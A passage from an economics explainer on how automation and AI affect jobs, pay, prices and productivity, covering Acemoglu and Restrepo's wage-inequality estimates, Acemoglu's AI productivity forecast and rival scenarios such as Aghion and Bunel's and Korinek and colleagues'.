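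| Touch screens, McDonald's | Not measured | Not measured | Hourly pay the same to within 0.6% | Big Mac the same to within 0.4% | Not measured | Ordering and paying | Weak on cause |
| Tablets, US restaurant chain | No clear change | No clear change in waiters on duty | Slightly more in tips | Not measured | Sales per waiter up about 1% | Paying, reordering drinks | Strong on bills, moderate on staffing |
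| Self-checkout | 4% to 6% fewer cashiers at three Korean shops | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Small gain per paid hour | Scanning and bagging | Weak |
| Self-service petrol | About a quarter fewer attendants for the same sales | Not measured | Not measured | 4.4 cents a gallon lower in rural Oregon | Up a third per attendant, much less counting drivers' time | Filling the tank | Moderate |
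| Unstaffed petrol stations, Netherlands | Cashiers removed, number not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 1.7% to 3.2% lower | Not measured | Paying at the pump | Fairly strong on prices |
| Barcode scanners | No clear change | Payroll per worker down 5.5%, through hours or pay | Not separable from hours | At least 1.4% lower | Up 4.5% | None | Moderate |
| Payment machines, Singapore | Not measured | 25 fewer minutes at the till per shift, spent on other work | No direct change | Not measured | Scanning 10.9% faster | Paying | Strong on speed |
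| AI in office work | Fewer young people hired, cause disputed | Danish users' hours changed by less than 2% | Danish users' pay changed by less than 2% | Not measured | Up 15% to 46% on some tasks, less in finished products | Usually none | Strong on some tasks, weak on jobs |

Pay hardly rose in any of these cases, and the clearest gain was about 11 cents an hour in tips. Staffing usually fell by less than the work the machine took over. Prices fell at petrol stations and probably in supermarkets with scanners, but most of the studies did not measure prices.

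### Why the results differ

Automation saves more when it eliminates work than when it shifts the work to someone else. Scanners eliminated the need to key in prices, while self-checkout only moved the scanning to customers. AI can do either. Using it to draft a report eliminates most of the typing, though a colleague may have to check the result. Putting a poor chatbot in front of support staff makes customers spend their own time rephrasing questions. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) lists automated phone menus and self-checkout as examples of the so-so automation that Acemoglu fears most.

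How much of a job the machine does also matters. A kiosk takes orders but can't carry food, so Korean restaurants with kiosks employed only slightly fewer servers. The Dutch stations removed the last person on site, so they could stop paying for staff altogether. Most AI tools still do only part of an office job, so at first firms are more likely to hire fewer people or give employees other work than to remove a whole department.

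Lower prices can bring work back if customers buy a lot more. In the hypothetical shop with self-checkout, cashiers lose $250,000 in pay and the remaining staff cost $1 million, so sales would have to rise by 25% to restore total pay. But passing on the whole saving would cut prices by just 0.5%, and no grocer could expect such a small cut to raise sales that much.

A firm that writes software to order has a better chance of keeping its developers. Suppose their pay is 80% of its costs, and AI costs $856 a month for each developer paid $12,000, as in the earlier example. If each developer produces 46% more, the cost of a project falls by about 21%. The firm then needs 46% more business to keep everyone, which is possible if its clients have a long list of software they want. If AI raises output by only 10%, the cost falls by about 2% and the firm needs 10% more business. The better tool reduces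 the labour needed per project by far more, but the firm needs less extra business for each 1% fall in cost.

Competition affects who gets the saving. Customers seem to have received more of it at petrol stations, where prices are easy to compare, than at McDonald's. Firms that sell AI-assisted services probably fall between the two, depending on how easily clients can compare suppliers' work.

### Automation and American wage inequality

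None of these machines created or displaced enough jobs to change pay across a whole country. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the combined effect of all automation in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). According to MIT News, they found that automation explains 50% to 70% of the changes in wage gaps between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. They compared about 500 groups, defined by sex, education, age, ethnicity and immigration status.

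Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on machinery, software and robots to estimate how much automation had reduced labour's share in each of 49 industries. They then calculated each group's losses from where its members worked and how often they did routine jobs, which machines can most easily take over. Suppose automation removes 10% of labour's tasks in car making. A group that earns 30% of its pay there, and is twice as likely as the industry's average worker to do routine jobs, loses 6% of its tasks (0.3 × 2 × 10%). By their estimate, its wages fall by about 7% relative to a group that loses none.

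They estimate that automation cut the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% and those of women without one by 2.3%. These men's real earnings fell by about 15% over the period, so automation would account for nearly three fifths of the decline.

The 8.8% is less certain than the finding that these men fell behind other groups. Because the data only show differences between groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo need a model to estimate the gain all groups shared. If that gain was larger than they estimate, real wages fell by less. The decline of unions and other changes also hurt the same people. Acemoglu told MIT News that the findings are controversial because they leave less for such causes to explain, and added that unions' bargaining power can affect how fast firms automate. Patrick Kline, a labour economist at Berkeley, called the result "intriguing" and expected it to restart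 the argument over technology and labour-market institutions.

The estimates also don't isolate self-checkout, although MIT News uses it to explain the study, because industry totals combine kiosks with stock-control software and everything else that shops install.

Interviewing Acemoglu in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen objected more broadly that automation has made whole populations richer since the Industrial Revolution. He cited Barany, Patel and Siegel's study of France up to 2019, which found no harm to labour's share of income. He added that the American share had slipped only from 62% to 60% if company stock given to employees counts as pay. Acemoglu, who had not seen the French study, replied that evidence from firms and industries is very clear, while national totals also reflect business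 moving from one kind of firm to another.

A fall in labour's share from 62% to 60% costs workers about 3% of their income for a given level of output, which is fairly small. But that share can stay nearly constant while some workers lose a great deal and others gain, so Cowen's figures don't contradict the estimates of inequality.

### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the same way of thinking to AI's effect on total factor productivity. The paper first appeared in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting that says how much a cost saving in one activity adds to a whole economy's productivity:

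**Productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving**

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, lists the inputs to his estimate. AI could do tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of the economy. It would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of their cost, so the total saving would be 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu also gives a lower figure of about 0.55%, which assumes that AI saves less on harder tasks.

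The yearly gain forecast for AI is about the same as the 0.08% that Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply for automation from 1980 to 2016.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published it.

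| Forecast | Share of economy exposed | Part of that share where firms use AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
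| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. The table converts these to percentages, so multiplying across those rows gives a lower result than the one shown.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because several of their inputs are higher and the differences multiply. Putting their exposed share alone into Acemoglu's calculation raises his result to 2.0%. Their adoption rate alone would raise it to 1.4%, and their cost saving alone to 1.0%.

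### Inputs that newer evidence has overtaken

The 20% figure for exposed work now looks too low. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), Acemoglu says he based the figure on what models could do at the time and how he expected them to develop. He thought they would manage simple office tasks by the end of the 2020s and take longer to handle work that needs judgement. AI's results on freelance projects show that it can already do much more than simple office tasks, although those projects aren't a sample of the economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also applies Acemoglu's method to a wider range of occupations.

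The adoption rate is harder to judge. Acemoglu says in his essay that he based it on how long electricity, computers and computer vision took to spread. People have adopted chatbots much faster, but an employee who asks a chatbot for help hasn't necessarily automated a task at a profit.

Acemoglu's 27% saving is the average from two early experiments, including the customer-support study. Newer models save more time on many tasks, and when AI finishes a whole project by itself, the client saves most of the fee. But much of the gain can disappear before it reaches a finished product, as it did for developers on GitHub. So 27% may be too low an estimate of the saving on a single task and still too high for everything a firm sells.

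Doubling both the exposed share and the adoption rate, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a productivity gain of 2.7% over ten years, nearly as much as the 3% that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to 36 years of automation. If the added tasks are harder and the average saving drops to 20%, the gain is 2.0%. Either gain would make AI considerably better than a so-so technology, and neither requires assumptions close to the extreme scenario.

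The formula leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses the effect on research in a single sentence, although AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields use computing power in place of people. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, doubling that rate would leave it about 10% higher after a decade. This omitted effect could be more than ten times Acemoglu's entire forecast, but that is uncertain because it depends on research speeding up soon and on firms using the results.

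Even a correct productivity figure would miss some of what people gain. American GDP is around $30 trillion, so 0.66% of it is about $200 billion a year. The consumer surveys already put the yearly value of AI tools to American users at $172 billion, nearly all of which GDP leaves out.

### Acemoglu's view in 2026

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected small gains, with productivity rising by about 0.55% over the decade and GDP by 1% to 1.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. GDP rises by more because firms also invest more. Acemoglu said very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), which he doubted was near.

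He has since conceded part of the case against him. In his July essay, he writes that models have developed far faster than he and many others expected. He told The Washington Post, as quoted by MIT News, that progress had accelerated at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, especially in coding and simple cognitive tasks. He also signed a statement calling for urgent preparation, according to the MIT Stone Center. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In an October debate, collected in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative".

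A person can expect small gains and still want governments to prepare for enormous ones. But if models have improved much faster than Acemoglu assumed, his forecast should rise, unless firms are adopting them more slowly or saving less than he assumed.

His essay gives reasons to expect slow adoption. New York and London had power stations in 1881, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. His other example is speech recognition. He injured his arms in 1997 and began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already about 95% accurate. He expected rapid progress, but the company that bought Dragon went bankrupt, later owners concentrated on business customers, and he thinks dictation on a PC today is only slightly better than in 2000. Even at 99% accuracy, a 200-word email contains two wrong words on average, and the writer has to reread all of it to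 find them.

Dragon's history is a weak guide to AI's because one company's collapse could hold back dictation software for years, whereas several large firms now compete to sell AI. Electricity is the better comparison because factories had to reorganise to get the most from it, as offices must with AI.

### How AI differs from a kiosk

AI has improved much faster than self-checkout did. Rapid improvement makes larger gains more likely, since a tool that is barely worth buying this year may save most of the cost of a task next year. But it does not by itself spread those gains more widely, and it may make workers' losses worse if they have less time to retrain before AI can do the next part of their job.

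AI also reaches well-paid work. If a machine costs $5 for each hour of labour it replaces, it saves $10 when it replaces a cashier paid $15 an hour and $55 when it replaces an analyst paid $60. The productivity effect per hour displaced is therefore larger than with self-checkout. Such a machine might also narrow the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, reversing the pattern that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1980 to 2016. But the analyst's lost pay goes to employers, customers and AI suppliers, and the cashier benefits only as far as prices fall. If part of the $60 was a premium that the analyst can't earn elsewhere, society's gain is also smaller than the employer's.

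AI may make discoveries, which kiosks have never done. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. Discoveries could bring much larger gains than automation because many firms can use the same idea at once. They could also spread the gains more widely, depending on who owns the idea. Anyone can use a published proof, but a patent on a new drug lets its owner charge a high price for years.

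Having few suppliers probably means that the gains will be shared more narrowly, and it gives no reason to expect larger ones. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu sees concentrated ownership and corporate power as more urgent subjects than the future of capitalism. The software company's spending on AI illustrates how much suppliers could take. If a software developer costs $12,000 a month and AI cuts the time the same work takes by 32%, the saving is about $3,800, of which the main supplier collects $856. A supplier with no rivals could charge several times as much before the company stopped buying. Competition between AI companies, including those whose models other firms can download and run, leaves customers with more of the saving.

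### What advanced AI could do to labour's share

Workers' share of income can shrink even when the economy gains a lot. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation always lowers labour's share of value added and new tasks always raise it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

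Total pay could still rise in such an economy. Output has to grow by a third to make up for a fall in labour's share from 60% to 45%, which takes just over two years at 15% a year. If output grew by half, total pay would rise by 12.5% and total income from capital would roughly double. Workers as a whole would be better off, but someone who had lost their job and owned no shares might not be.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. In the substantial scenario, AI raises GDP by 8% and lowers cognitive employment by 4% by 2030. The median answers in Korinek and colleagues' survey of American adults are consistent with this scenario. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment by 2030.

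Moll and Imas expect rapid progress in AI but think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% more reasonable. If growth without AI would be 2%, their range would make GDP 21% to 34% higher after ten years, compared with the 1.5% that Acemoglu predicted.

Falling prices for what AI makes can raise labour's share of spending. Suppose a household spends $50 on things AI makes and $50 on things people make. The price of the AI products then halves, and the household buys 25% more of them. It now spends $31 on them and $69 on things people make, such as restaurant meals or nursing, so labour's share has risen from 50% to 69%. But if the household buys three times as many AI products, it spends $75 on them and only $25 on people's work. Labour's share also falls if AI learns to do more of the work that people still do. In the first case, if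 a third of the $69 went to AI instead, labour's share would fall to 46%.

Economists who expect broad gains usually expect them to come from new tasks as well as lower prices. Acemoglu told Cowen that 40% to 50% of the work Americans do now is related to tasks that appeared after the war. Cowen pointed out that many of these tasks came from machines and computers, and Acemoglu agreed. Acemoglu also said that Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, while American companies did much less of this. That suggests employers have some choice about how much a technology helps their workers.

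A machine can also make people more useful in work they already do. Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes the Conversable Economist blog, gives himself as an example in *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026). When articles went online, he could check citations without walking to the library, so he began checking many more. Acemoglu proposes a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle with a lesson, so teachers can help them sooner. If schools want better teaching, they need as many teachers as before, and perhaps more.

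Demand for new or better work protects pay only while people do that work better or more cheaply than AI. Earlier machines did one job and left most new tasks to people. Self-checkout machines, for example, can't learn to help confused customers, so staff do it. People may also be needed to check an AI system's output, but a year later the system may be able to do that too.
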